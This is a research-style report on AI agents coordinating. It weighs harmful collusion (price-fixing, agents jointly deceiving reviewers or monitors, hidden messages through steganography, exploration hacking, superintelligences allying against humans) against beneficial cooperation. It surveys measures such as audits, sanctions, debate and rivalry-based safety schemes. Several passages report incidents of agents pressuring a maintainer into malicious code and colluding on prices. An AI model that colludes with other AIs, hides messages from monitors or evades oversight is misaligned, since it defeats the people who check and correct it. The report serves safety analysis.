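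*Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi-agent*, another forum post, suggests more specifically that agents made the sacrifices because OpenAI rewarded them for their group's total score. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their own task, so the group expects to solve one. If one agent gives up its task to find information that raises the other four's chances to 60%, the group expects to solve 2.4. Training would reinforce this sacrifice if the reward were shared, but would discourage it if agents were rewarded individually, because the agent's own expected score falls from 0.2 to 0. The mechanism makes sense, but the post relies partly on OpenAI's older work on games such as Dota 2 to infer that the company used it.

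A reply to that post suggests that the agents may simply have learned to follow instructions they came across, as a helper on a team must. If so, we would expect agents to make sacrifices when asked, whether or not the group benefits. The incident partly fits both explanations. Many of the experiments that involved a sacrifice followed a recruiter's request, but the first agents to gather information about the scorer volunteered, and the agent that removed its experiment had weighed the benefits against the risk.

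Other experiments lend the training explanation some support. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), language model agents trained with collective rewards reasoned more about one another and offered more help as training progressed. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce parts of the incident, found that agents asked others for help much more often when told in the prompt that they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers fairly call this "crude evidence", since telling a model about its training is not the same as training it.

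*Liquid intelligence* reports some evidence on the other side, from a small test with a public goods game, in which players can pay into a shared pool. GPT-5.6 Sol differed only very slightly from GPT-4.1-nano, an older and much smaller model, in its willingness to cooperate with copies of itself. But Sol made up only about 5% of the agents in the incident, and OpenAI has locked away the model behind the rest. A simple game may also be a poor guide to what a model does after hours of failing at an impossible task.

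Other companies' agents have behaved similarly. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. These companies may also train their models for teamwork, so these cases don't rule out such training as the explanation, but they make it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's training caused the behaviour.

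It is plausible that teamwork training led the agents to look for one another, and OpenAI's account of its own training is the best evidence for this. But the agents also had impossible tasks and very large budgets, and they had learned from human writing about asking colleagues for help. Any of these could have had the same effect. A developer could isolate the effect of teamwork training by training two copies of a model, only one of them for teamwork, and giving both the same impossible tasks. If the copy with teamwork training looked for other agents much more often, improving authorised teamwork would risk increasing unauthorised teamwork, unless the developer also taught the model when not to cooperate.

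## Can harmful coordination be blocked without blocking the beneficial kind?

A selective measure, such as teaching a model when not to cooperate, would stop some coordination and leave the rest alone. Selective measures decide what to stop based on who gets hurt or whether the agents act openly. Blunt measures, such as cutting agents off from one another, make all coordination harder. They are easier to apply because nobody has to decide which coordination is harmful, but they hinder the fishing fleets as well as the sellers.

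| Kind | Measure | Obstacle it raises | Effect on collusion | Cost to wanted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Isolating agents | Sharing discoveries and agreeing on an outcome | Stops explicit deals, but not price matching | Agents duplicate work and overload shared systems |
| Blunt | Mixing different models | Equilibrium selection | Weakens shared expectations | Conventions form less easily |
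| Blunt | Adding noise or delay | Seeing who defected | Lowers the profit, rarely to zero | The same loss |
| Blunt | Short-sighted learning | Valuing future rewards | Stops it in the long run | Loses dilemmas, spares common-interest games |
| Selective | Contracts for approved agreements only | None for colluders, but removes one for others | Leaves it as hard as before | Delay and the cost of approval |
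| Selective | Sanctions | Makes coordination less profitable | Works if audits find it | Penalties for innocent agents |
| Selective | Rewards for reporting | Trust between colluders | Makes silence risky | False reports |
| Selective | Audits | None directly, but sanctions need them | Finds deals that leave traces | Expense and loss of privacy |
| Selective | Training agents to refuse | Finding a willing partner | Works if the agent recognises the harm | Refusals of harmless teamwork |

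### Blunt measures

Isolating agents may not even stop them from colluding. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical costs competed on price. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

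In another experiment, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system, which in one run accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Isolation didn't stop the collusion in the earlier experiment, and it didn't help these agents share the system, though the tasks are too different to compare closely. Isolation does less harm when a job divides neatly. Agents that searched for software flaws together found about as many per unit of computing as agents that searched separately, at least in the parts of the code that both groups covered.

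Using a mix of models weakens the shared expectations that copies of one model have. In the market Keppo and colleagues studied, this lowered prices, though not to fully competitive levels. Mixing models also makes useful conventions harder to establish, but it should help when agents need to make different choices, which copies of one model can fail to do. In an early version of one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave their branch of a shared software project exactly the same name.

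Noise can trigger punishment when nobody has defected. Suppose two grim-trigger players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection, and a single mistake leads to permanent defection. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 if there are no mistakes, and defecting is worth 14. If mistakes happen in 5% of rounds, the value of cooperating falls to about 24. It falls to 14 only when they happen in 44% of rounds. Moderate noise therefore makes collusion less profitable without giving either seller a reason to undercut, and it reduces the fleets' gains from cooperating just as much.

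Short-sighted learning is more effective, since domination-avoiding learners eventually stop fixing prices. They also stop protecting the lake.

A regulator can make any of these measures more selective by applying it only where outsiders want competition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives several examples from human markets. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others notice. The European Commission stopped container shipping companies from signalling future price rises through public announcements. After a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the three established ones began selling the cheap plans they had avoided. Rules like these would do harm at the lake, where secret catches would make overfishing easier, but a regulator can usually tell a market from a fishery without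 knowing the agents' intentions.

### Contracts, sanctions and rewards for reporting

An enforceable contract can help the fleets without helping the sellers. The fleets' agents propose an agreement, and a public body checks who would be affected and decides whether to approve it. If the body approves, inspectors measure the catch and a court fines anyone who breaks the terms.

If the fine for overfishing is 3, a fleet that overfishes while the other holds back earns 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 3 for limiting its catch. If the other fleet overfishes, a fleet earns 1 − 3 = −2 by overfishing too, compared with 0 for limiting its catch. Limiting the catch is better in both cases, so the fleets don't need patience, memory or trust to cooperate. Even domination-avoiding learners would learn to limit their catch. Sellers could write an identical contract about prices, but no court would enforce it.

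The contract lets a regulator keep a blunt measure, such as short-sighted learning, and make exceptions for approved agreements. It doesn't make collusion any harder. The main drawbacks are delay and the risk that the approving body listens more to the companies than to the people they affect. The body must also be able to verify compliance, which is easier for a catch limit than for a promise to "act responsibly".

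Sanctions make unwanted coordination less profitable. For AI agents, the *Mapping* survey proposes penalties in the reward, loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from the market. It cites an experiment in which Chica and colleagues added a penalty to Q-learning sellers' updates whenever their prices exceeded the market average. With a large enough penalty, collusion almost disappeared. But someone has to build the penalty into the sellers' software, which the sellers' owners would not want to do.

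Whether a fine stops only harmful coordination depends on how well the audit distinguishes it from the beneficial kind. Suppose an audit catches two grim-trigger sellers in 10% of the rounds in which both keep prices high. With a discount factor of 0.9, undercutting becomes worthwhile once the expected fine exceeds 1.6 per round, so the fine has to be above 16. If the same audit wrongly flags the fleets in 2% of rounds, a fine of 17 costs them only 0.34 per round, and they continue to cooperate. If it wrongly flags the fleets in 10% of rounds, the fine stops them from cooperating too.

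The survey calls the difficulty of telling harmful from beneficial coordination the boundary problem. It names two more problems that matter particularly for sanctions. The attribution problem is that investigators may be unable to establish which agent, or which part of its training, produced the collusion. The identity problem is that a developer can relaunch a banned agent as a slightly altered version with a clean record. Fining the company that profits from the agent would avoid most of the identity problem and give the company a reason to test its agents before using them. But the survey warns that this may be unfair to companies that never programmed their agents to collude.

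Rewards for reporting exploit the lack of trust between colluders. The European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a US Justice Department official recently urged companies that discover possible misconduct to apply for leniency before finishing their own investigations.

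Suppose two colluding sellers each face a fine of 10, with a 10% chance of having to pay it in any round. At a discount factor of 0.9, continued collusion is worth (3 − 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to each. If either reports, prices become competitive permanently, which is worth 10 to each. The first to report pays no fine, and the other pays 10. If both report at once, each has a 50% chance of being first.

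| The seller's payoff | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 20 | 0 |
| **Report** | 10 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt in which both sellers do best if both stay silent. Staying silent makes sense only for a seller who thinks the rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. If the authorities also pay the first seller to report a reward of more than 10, reporting is better whatever the rival does.

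The survey lists several ways this could go wrong with AI agents. They might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Colluders might exclude an agent that once reported them. An agent that drifted into high prices by trial and error may not represent its behavior as collusion, and so have nothing to confess.

A rule that the survey attributes to Banerjee avoids this last problem. A platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. The rule can work even if sellers don't know they are colluding, because it makes undercutting safe. If it works as intended, the platform never has to pay. On a lake, the same guarantee would protect the first fleet to overfish, so this rule too is selective only if a regulator applies it where coordination is harmful.

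### Audits and refusals

The survey recommends keeping logs of agents' messages, actions and use of memory. Automated monitors can then flag suspicious patterns, and auditors can replay an interaction with some details changed. For example, a seller that raises its price only when its rival's price is visible is worth investigating. But copies of one model often act alike without coordinating, so similar behaviour by itself is weak evidence of coordination.

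The sheer number of transcripts makes human review very difficult. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, and the company widened the search to about 481 million. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 4,000 people a full working year.

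Random checks are much more likely to find large conspiracies than small ones. If each conspirator produces one transcript, an auditor who reads one transcript in a thousand has a 50% chance of reading at least one from a group of 700 conspirators, but only a 0.2% chance with a group of two. The auditor also has to recognise the conspiracy in the transcript, and may do so only after the damage is done. Slowing the agents down would help, but it would also slow beneficial cooperation.

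Penalising agents for what an audit finds can make the next audit harder. Anderson argues that if bad behaviour earns a high reward, adding a language model to grade it will pressure agents to hide it better, or even to collude in deceiving the grader.

Developers can also train agents to refuse harmful joint action. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is central to their training. Under it, Claude should not aid, collude with or join other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour such as evading oversight or deceiving the people responsible for Claude. It should also report such behaviour to the appropriate people, even if they haven't asked.

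The constitution allows ordinary teamwork. Claude may give instructions to helper agents. It should be courteous to agents outside its chain of command if they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. In a negotiation, it should be honest with the other side but not represent that side's interests. It should treat instructions from agents with no authority over it only as information, and this would apply to requests on an unauthorised message board.

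These rules about other AIs mainly protect human oversight, so they are less suited to preventing price-fixing. A shop owner may be happy for an agent to keep prices high, in which case the agent would not be deceiving anyone it answers to. Preventing price-fixing would then depend on the constitution's more general concern for people outside the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude does not always behave as the document intends, and its agents fixed prices in experiments the company published seven months later.

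Training can also backfire. Anderson describes how Claude began forming illegal cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic introduced training meant partly to help it resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for a later model, Opus 4.8. Resisting exploitation and refusing to exploit others are separate lessons, so a developer probably has to teach both.

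### Abilities that serve both ends

Collusion needs several of the same abilities as beneficial cooperation, which makes it harder to develop only the abilities that help cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperative AI, explains why these abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harmful ends.

- Commitment lets a fleet promise to limit its catch and be believed. It also lets a seller make a credible threat to start a price war.
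- Understanding what others think helps an agent find a fair compromise, but also helps it deceive them.
- Punishment upholds norms against overfishing, and it upholds cartels.
- An agent that can influence how others learn can lead them to cooperate or extort them.

The same ability can serve both attack and defence. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent could use commitments to threaten others, or to protect itself by committing never to give in to threats. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that successful cooperation often depends on coercion, such as punishing people who break a useful norm, so removing all coercion would also remove much of what makes cooperation work.

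Differential technology development means trying to develop safer technologies before more dangerous ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's example is the seat belt, which would have saved more lives if it had arrived before fast cars. The foundation says it is not yet clear what this would mean for cooperative AI, partly because it is hard to design protection against accidents that haven't happened.

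Still, it seems reasonable to prioritize methods for verifying a catch, registers of approved agreements and tests for collusion, since these are all much more useful to the fleets than to a cartel. Private ways for agents to bind themselves and better methods for shaping opponents are useful to both, and could come later.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests giving agents cooperative dispositions, such as helping strangers, returning favours and caring whether others achieve their goals, while limiting the research's side effects on general capabilities. But these dispositions are not equally safe. Two sellers can keep prices high by returning each other's favours. Caring about others protects customers only if the agent's concern includes them, so concern for outsiders would be the best disposition to develop first.

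However, delay may achieve little, because Weis and colleagues' networks learned to influence one another just by training with varied partners, and companies have commercial reasons to train their agents that way. If the dual-use abilities will emerge anyway, the protective work is more urgent, and withholding a few research papers won't replace it.

### Does harmful coordination have to be secret?

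Selective measures would be much easier to apply if colluders always had to hide, because a regulator could then allow open agreements and concentrate on finding hidden ones. Fleets, for example, can negotiate in public, while sellers who do so risk prosecution.

Tacit collusion undermines this plan because there may be no agreement to find. Anthropic's pricing agents needed only public listings to collude. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. Openness can itself make collusion possible, as it did for the shipping companies that announced their price rises.

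An open channel also offers no protection unless somebody watches it. SiliconANGLE reports that AI agents used a public but long-dormant wiki to coordinate, leaving about 17,000 posts there. Even a monitored channel can carry hidden messages. In an experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers asked GPT-4 to hide messages in innocent-looking text, and it got them past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well be better at this.

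Some beneficial cooperation happens in private. Companies that warn each other about a security flaw, for example, have to keep the details from attackers. They can still show their messages to an auditor, so the useful test is whether agents are willing to let a trusted outsider see their messages.

Access to outside enforcement separates harmful from beneficial coordination more reliably than secrecy does. A cartel can't sue a member that cheats, so it has to rely on its own punishments, which work only if members are patient, can see one another's prices and agree on what counts as cheating. Fleets with an enforceable contract avoid most of these difficulties. Their advantage comes from courts and regulators, so it favors beneficial coordination only to the extent that those institutions judge well which agreements to support.

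The lack of court enforcement could become less of an obstacle to collusion. Hammond and colleagues think that advanced AI systems may be able to make credible commitments in new ways, or let one another inspect how they will behave. Colluding agents could then enforce their own deals. Developers therefore have a good reason to connect such commitments to a public register from the start.

### Rival firms that should agree on safety but not on prices

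Two rival makers of electric bicycles use AI agents to buy battery cells from the same suppliers. The agents should agree to buy only cells that pass a fire test, but they should not agree on how much to pay.

The safety standard and the price can both be the same prisoner's dilemma. On the safety standard, the firms cooperate by paying extra for tested cells, though each would save money by buying untested ones. On the price, they cooperate by bidding low, though each could secure more cells by outbidding the other. If both games have the payoffs from the start of this report, a simple learner will treat them alike, even though the safety agreement protects people who live in buildings where the bicycles charge and the price agreement takes money from the suppliers.

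The firms could separate the two decisions as follows:

1. Their agents negotiate the standard on a recorded channel, using a form with fields for the test, the pass mark and the starting date. The form has no space for prices, quantities or free text.
2. A safety regulator consults suppliers, customers and fire services, and approves the standard if it is justified.
3. The firms sign a contract with a fine of 3 for buying untested cells, and an independent laboratory checks deliveries. Buying tested cells is now the better choice whatever the rival does.
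4. The agents submit sealed bids for the cells and see past market prices only as delayed averages. No contract covers the bids.
5. Auditors replay some of the auctions with the rival's past bids changed. If an agent's bid follows those changes, they investigate how it got the information and why it reacted.
6. Each firm instructs its agent to refuse any discussion of prices and to report attempts to start one. The first firm to report a price agreement gets immunity and a reward.

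This approach uses blunt measures to control prices and outside enforcement to uphold the safety standard. The agents no longer need to trust or punish each other to maintain the safety agreement, so the restrictions on bidding do little to weaken it.

Some collusion could still get through. The agents might use the pass mark as a code, so that a test at 61 degrees means a bid of 61. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the number itself. It would be harder to stop the firms from proposing a standard that only one favoured supplier can meet, or one that keeps a new bicycle maker out of the market, because the text would mention only safety and the agents might sincerely describe it as a safety measure.

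Shared costs also make collusion harder to detect. If the test adds €2 to the cost of each cell, both firms may raise the price of their bicycles by the same amount. Competing firms often pass on a cost they all face, and colluding firms could use the €2 as a signal. An auditor can't tell from a single price rise which has happened, but might learn more by checking whether prices fall when testing becomes cheaper.

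A similar argument is now under way about AI companies themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down AI development together. As the headline indicates, the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

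The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have several legal routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

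The bicycle example is a reason to prefer the routes with more oversight. A joint slowdown could prevent a disaster, but it could also protect the leading companies from new rivals. A broad exemption would let the companies decide which agreements count as safety measures. A regulator could instead approve a particular pause for a stated reason and a limited time, while still prosecuting any agreement to fix prices.

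## Do safety plans that need AI agents to fail at coordinating conflict with plans that need them to cooperate?

AI companies need a safe way to use systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. One idea is to set such systems against one another, so that each has a reason to expose the others' mistakes and lies. This fails if the systems collude. Meanwhile, researchers in cooperative AI are trying to make agents better at reaching and keeping agreements. If collusion depends on the same ability, progress in either effort could set back the other.

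### Setting AI systems against one another

Eric Drexler argues that people can use very capable AI without trusting any single system. He says the idea dates to about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. Drexler set it out in a 2019 report, republished it in 2022, and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

Suppose a government wants to rebuild its power grid. Under Drexler's scheme, several AI models compete to write plans and criticise one another's. People then choose a plan, advised by other systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out small parts of the work, and separate systems check the budget and progress and report to people. A model that hid a weakness in its plan would need the critics, advisers and inspectors not to report it.

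Drexler lists conditions that make such a conspiracy easier or harder:

| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot works even if some refuse | The plot fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar systems with shared histories and goals | Different systems, some with opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited communication |
| Repeated decisions that the others can see | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
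| Everyone knows about these circumstances | The systems lack this knowledge |

He thinks developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column, because a variety of proposals and critics also produces better answers.

Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a hidden weakness. If the critics decide independently, ten of them all keep quiet 35% of the time, and twenty only 12% of the time. But twenty copies of one model may all decide the same way, and then the chance that they all keep quiet stays close to 90%. Variety among the critics therefore matters more than how many there are. Drexler agrees that people should sometimes treat several copies as a single source.

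The pricing experiments only partly support Drexler's list, since mixing models and hiding information weakened collusion without ending it. However, the sellers in those experiments interacted repeatedly, while the AI critics in Drexler's plan would mostly make single decisions.

Debate applies the same idea with only two agents. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents argue about the answer to a question and a human judge pick the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The researchers hoped that both agents would do best by telling the truth, since an opponent could expose a lie.

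Researchers tested debate between AI agents using pictures of handwritten digits and a program as the judge. When the judge saw six random pixels of a digit, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest agent and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time, even though the researchers gave the liar the win if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge. The truth clearly had an advantage, but the experiment didn't test whether agents would collude, because the researchers had decided in advance who would lie and neither agent could gain by helping the other.

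In a strictly zero-sum game, two agents can't both gain from a deal. The danger is that they may also want something besides winning. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1, the loser gets −1, and each gets 0 for a draw. Both agents also gain *v* if people accept a particular false answer, which happens only if neither agent exposes it.

| | Other backs the false answer | Other exposes it |
|---|---|---|
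| **Back the false answer** | *v*, *v* | −1, 1 |
| **Expose it** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If *v* is 0.5, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and each agent does better by exposing the falsehood, whatever the other does. If *v* is 3, it is a stag hunt, and an agent should back the falsehood if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. Even when *v* is 0.5, two agents that debate repeatedly could sustain the falsehood with a grim trigger if their discount factor is at least 0.5. The reward for winning therefore has to outweigh anything the agents might both want, and a developer may not know what that is.

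Debate also needs agents to explore enough during training, and difficulty exploring is one of the obstacles to collusion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The argument requires a guarantee of sufficient exploration, which nobody can yet give. One worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour so that training cannot reinforce it. Two debaters that never try to expose each other won't learn that doing so is rewarded, just as two sellers that never undercut each other won't learn to compete. A developer therefore can't make debate safer simply by making exploration harder.

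Researchers are still developing debate as a training method. In one version, a model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models this way makes them less likely to earn high scores without doing what their developers wanted.

Other plans depend on rivalry more loosely. Customers rely on competition between companies to keep AI services cheap and reliable, and developers who use one AI system to monitor another rely on the two not to collude. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses the Foresight Institute's hope, set out in a book, that a variety of AIs will provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* compares rival superintelligences to nuclear powers, each afraid that the others would destroy it if it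 tried to take over.

Deterrence of this kind is a form of coordination. Each system holds back because the others would punish it, which is also how a cartel keeps prices high. This discourages the systems from attacking one another but gives them no reason to protect people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* raises the same concern, that AIs could restrain one another while acting toward humans like an unchecked government.

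### Would smarter systems find a way to cooperate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that safety plans that rely on rivalry between AIs will stop working as AI improves. If twenty superintelligences with different goals share the world with humanity, he expects them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. People couldn't join the agreement because they can't reliably predict what a superintelligence will do by studying its code. The superintelligences might be able to predict one another this way.

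In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI designs a very small machine, and another AI with a different goal checks the design for dangers. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, both AIs do better than they would by serving people honestly. In another version, which needs no such commitment, the designer hides code in the machine that the checker can see but people can't. The code is for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs.

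*A Common-Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* considers such methods plausible but unnecessary, and argues that AIs with different goals could ally for more ordinary reasons, as people often do. Two AIs that both expect people to shut them down could work together to prevent it without agreeing on what to do afterwards.

Drexler replied that these arguments describe a world of a few general-purpose minds, each with lasting goals of its own. He has in mind a wide variety of systems, many of which would do one limited task, such as testing a design, and pursue no aim beyond it. He also pointed out that he claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so describing one that doesn't does not refute the claim.

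Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answered that limited systems could still be extremely good at engineering, planning and finding security flaws, and that people could use them to build strong defences first. A theory of collusion will not settle this part of the dispute, which depends on how much limited systems can do and how quickly others would build stronger ones.

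Christiano, who also worked on the debate proposal, examined the problem in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). In his example, each of two agents can steal a cookie every day, which is worth 1. If the other agent stops the theft, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. On any single day, an agent does better by stopping the other. But if each lets the other steal as long as the other does the same, both gain 1 a day, which is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that steals while also stopping the other gains 2 that day but nothing later, because each agent then stops every theft and neither tries again.

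Christiano shows that even if a designer lets the agents meet only once to prevent this, they might still coordinate by making binding promises, reading each other's reasoning or exchanging messages. If the designer blocks all of these, one agent might still simulate the other. Christiano compares the designer's task to keeping a cookie from an agent that wants it but can't quite jump high enough to reach it. The designer has to rule out every other way of getting the cookie.

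Copies of one model may cooperate even in a single round. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy should expect it to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. Suppose an agent that reasons this way plays the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, and expects its partner to match its choice with probability *c*. Cooperating is worth 3*c* and defecting is worth *c* + 5(1 − *c*), so the agent cooperates if *c* is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. Limiting agents to single decisions may therefore not stop copies from colluding.

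Christiano was still not convinced that collusion is inevitable, because of how developers train neural networks. The standard method adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error on the cases it has just seen. Under simplifying assumptions, the model ends up doing nearly as well, on average, as any fixed alternative would have done on the same cases. An agent that ignored thefts would do worse than one that stopped them, so training would correct it, even if stopping thefts led to retaliation later. The same short-sightedness prevents Nisan and Zerah's learners from colluding. A developer who rewards agents for the result of a long joint task loses much of this protection, because letting a theft pass today can then raise the total reward.

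Some people take a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. They think a large, carefully designed ensemble could resist collusion, but two superintelligences in an open contest such as debate would probably learn to collude. The calculation about silent critics supports this view, as long as the critics really do differ from one another.

Adding critics is not always safe, however. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses a debate among superintelligences that all know the true answer. They answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, people must accept that answer. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer, and people accept the one with more support. The truth is slightly easier to support, so it wins if equal numbers of agents back each of two possible answers. Each agent mainly wants people to accept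 its answer and credit it, and also slightly prefers people to be wrong. If several agents gave the accepted answer, people credit one of them at random.

With two agents, both tell the truth. If the first lies, the second can contradict it and win alone, so the first has no reason to lie. With three, a tie is impossible, so if the first two disagree, the third decides the result. It chooses the lie because it slightly prefers people to be wrong. The first two anticipate this, so everyone lies. Sornwanee proves that, under a few further conditions, all the agents tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer people to be right.

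Real systems won't follow such a neat rule, since it depends on perfect foresight and on agents answering one at a time. But the agents lie without any secret agreement, because each has an incentive to be on the winning side. Having the critics answer before they see one another's answers would at least remove this incentive to follow the others.

### Why other researchers want agents to cooperate

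Research on cooperative AI addresses the opposite worry, that agents will fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent serve its owner faithfully is not enough, because faithful agents can still produce terrible results together. Two obedient fishing agents may empty a lake that both owners want to preserve. Agents in charge of weapons, trade or electricity could cause much more harm.

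*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes the field's aim as helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It groups the necessary abilities into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. In one of its examples, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A car in one of those lanes will make room only if the first car can commit to moving on instead of staying in that lane. Both owners gain if their cars can reach this agreement, even if the cars come from different companies.

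Researchers in the field treat collusion as a risk of their own success. *Open Problems* warns that better cooperation can harm people outside the group and weaken useful competition. Its examples include students sharing answers in an exam, officials soliciting bribes, and firms fixing prices. It still hypothesizes that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative ability usually benefit society.

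Three arguments support the hypothesis. Cooperation directly helps those who cooperate, while any harm to others is a secondary effect. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder, while improvements in cooperation add up. Historically, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

A secondary effect can be larger than the direct one, which is a problem for the first argument. In the table that added outsiders to the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation raises the players' combined payoff from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. If the players are fleets, the villages gain another 6, but if the players are sellers, the customers lose 6, which is more than the sellers gain. The researchers accept that the balance depends on the setting. The hypothesis also requires people to share in the new ability, and Yudkowsky predicts that they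 won't be able to.

*Open Problems* also looks for abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Sending unenforceable messages may be one, since agents can ignore the messages if listening doesn't benefit them. Contracts that bind everyone may be better than one-sided commitments, which are useful for threats. Favoring such abilities protects the agents from one another but doesn't protect outsiders. For example, two sellers could use messages and a joint contract to raise their prices without either coercing the other.

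Some safety methods also use cooperation to supervise AI. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains one agent to answer users and another to give it feedback, with the shared goal of producing safe answers without refusing harmless requests. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) found that competing debaters invented evidence, made overconfident claims and repeated each other's arguments. It proposes asking them to help the judge by filling gaps and checking quotations. Such agents have less reason to mislead the judge to win, but also less reason to expose each other, so the method depends heavily on giving them the right shared goal.

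### The argument that the plans conflict

The case for a conflict has four premises:

1. The same agents will take part in both kinds of plan.
2. Both kinds of plan concern the same ability, which is coordinating with other agents.
3. The agents will use this ability in similar settings.
4. Rivalry plans need agents to lack the ability, while cooperative AI needs them to have it.

If all four are true, every improvement in cooperation makes rivalry plans less safe.

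The first premise need not be true. A company could use one model to negotiate with other companies and a different one, with no training in teamwork, to look for faults in its plans. But training a capable model is expensive, so companies often use the same one for many jobs, and it brings any coordination skills it learns in one job to the others. Using separate models also helps only if they are different enough, because two models that learned from much the same text may share expectations even if neither has practised working with the other.

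The second premise is largely true, as the experiments with simple learners suggested. The Cooperative AI Foundation also teaches in its course that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

The settings differ more than the third premise suggests. Two debaters answer a question in front of a judge, and their developer controls what each can see. The two fleets, by contrast, bargain over a lake for years, and both owners want them to succeed. The developer can stop the debaters from communicating without making it harder for the fleets to talk.

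Some jobs require AI agents both to cooperate and to check each other. Suppose one agent writes software for a hospital and another reviews it. They should agree on file formats and deadlines, but the reviewer should never agree to pass faulty code. If both are rewarded when the software is ready, the reviewer has a reason to overlook faults. The developer could reward the reviewer for finding real faults, or add a second reviewer that sees only the code and never talks to the agent that wrote it. The second reviewer would know less about the project, though, and might miss more faults.

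The fourth premise doesn't distinguish what agents can do from what they actually do. Drexler's plan doesn't require systems incapable of colluding. Limited communication and one-off decisions remove opportunities to collude, and opposed goals make agents less inclined to. Cooperative AI needs agents that can reach agreements and are willing to when people approve. One agent could meet both requirements, for example by negotiating a fishing quota in one task and reporting a fellow reviewer's dishonesty in another.

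Selective measures, such as letting agents communicate only through recorded channels, are also compatible with both plans. Controlling channels works less well against the superintelligences Yudkowsky describes, which could coordinate by predicting one another instead of sending messages.

The remaining conflict is a matter of degree. In the debate example with *v* = 3, an agent exposes the falsehood if it is only 20% confident that its partner will stay silent, but backs it if it is 50% confident. Research that helps agents predict one another could raise their confidence past the one-third threshold without changing their goals. The developer would then have to compensate with a higher reward for exposing lies, or with more varied agents. If the agents' poor coordination were the only safeguard, as in the sceptics' case against algorithmic cartels, better coordination would defeat the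 plan entirely.

### One success or reliable success

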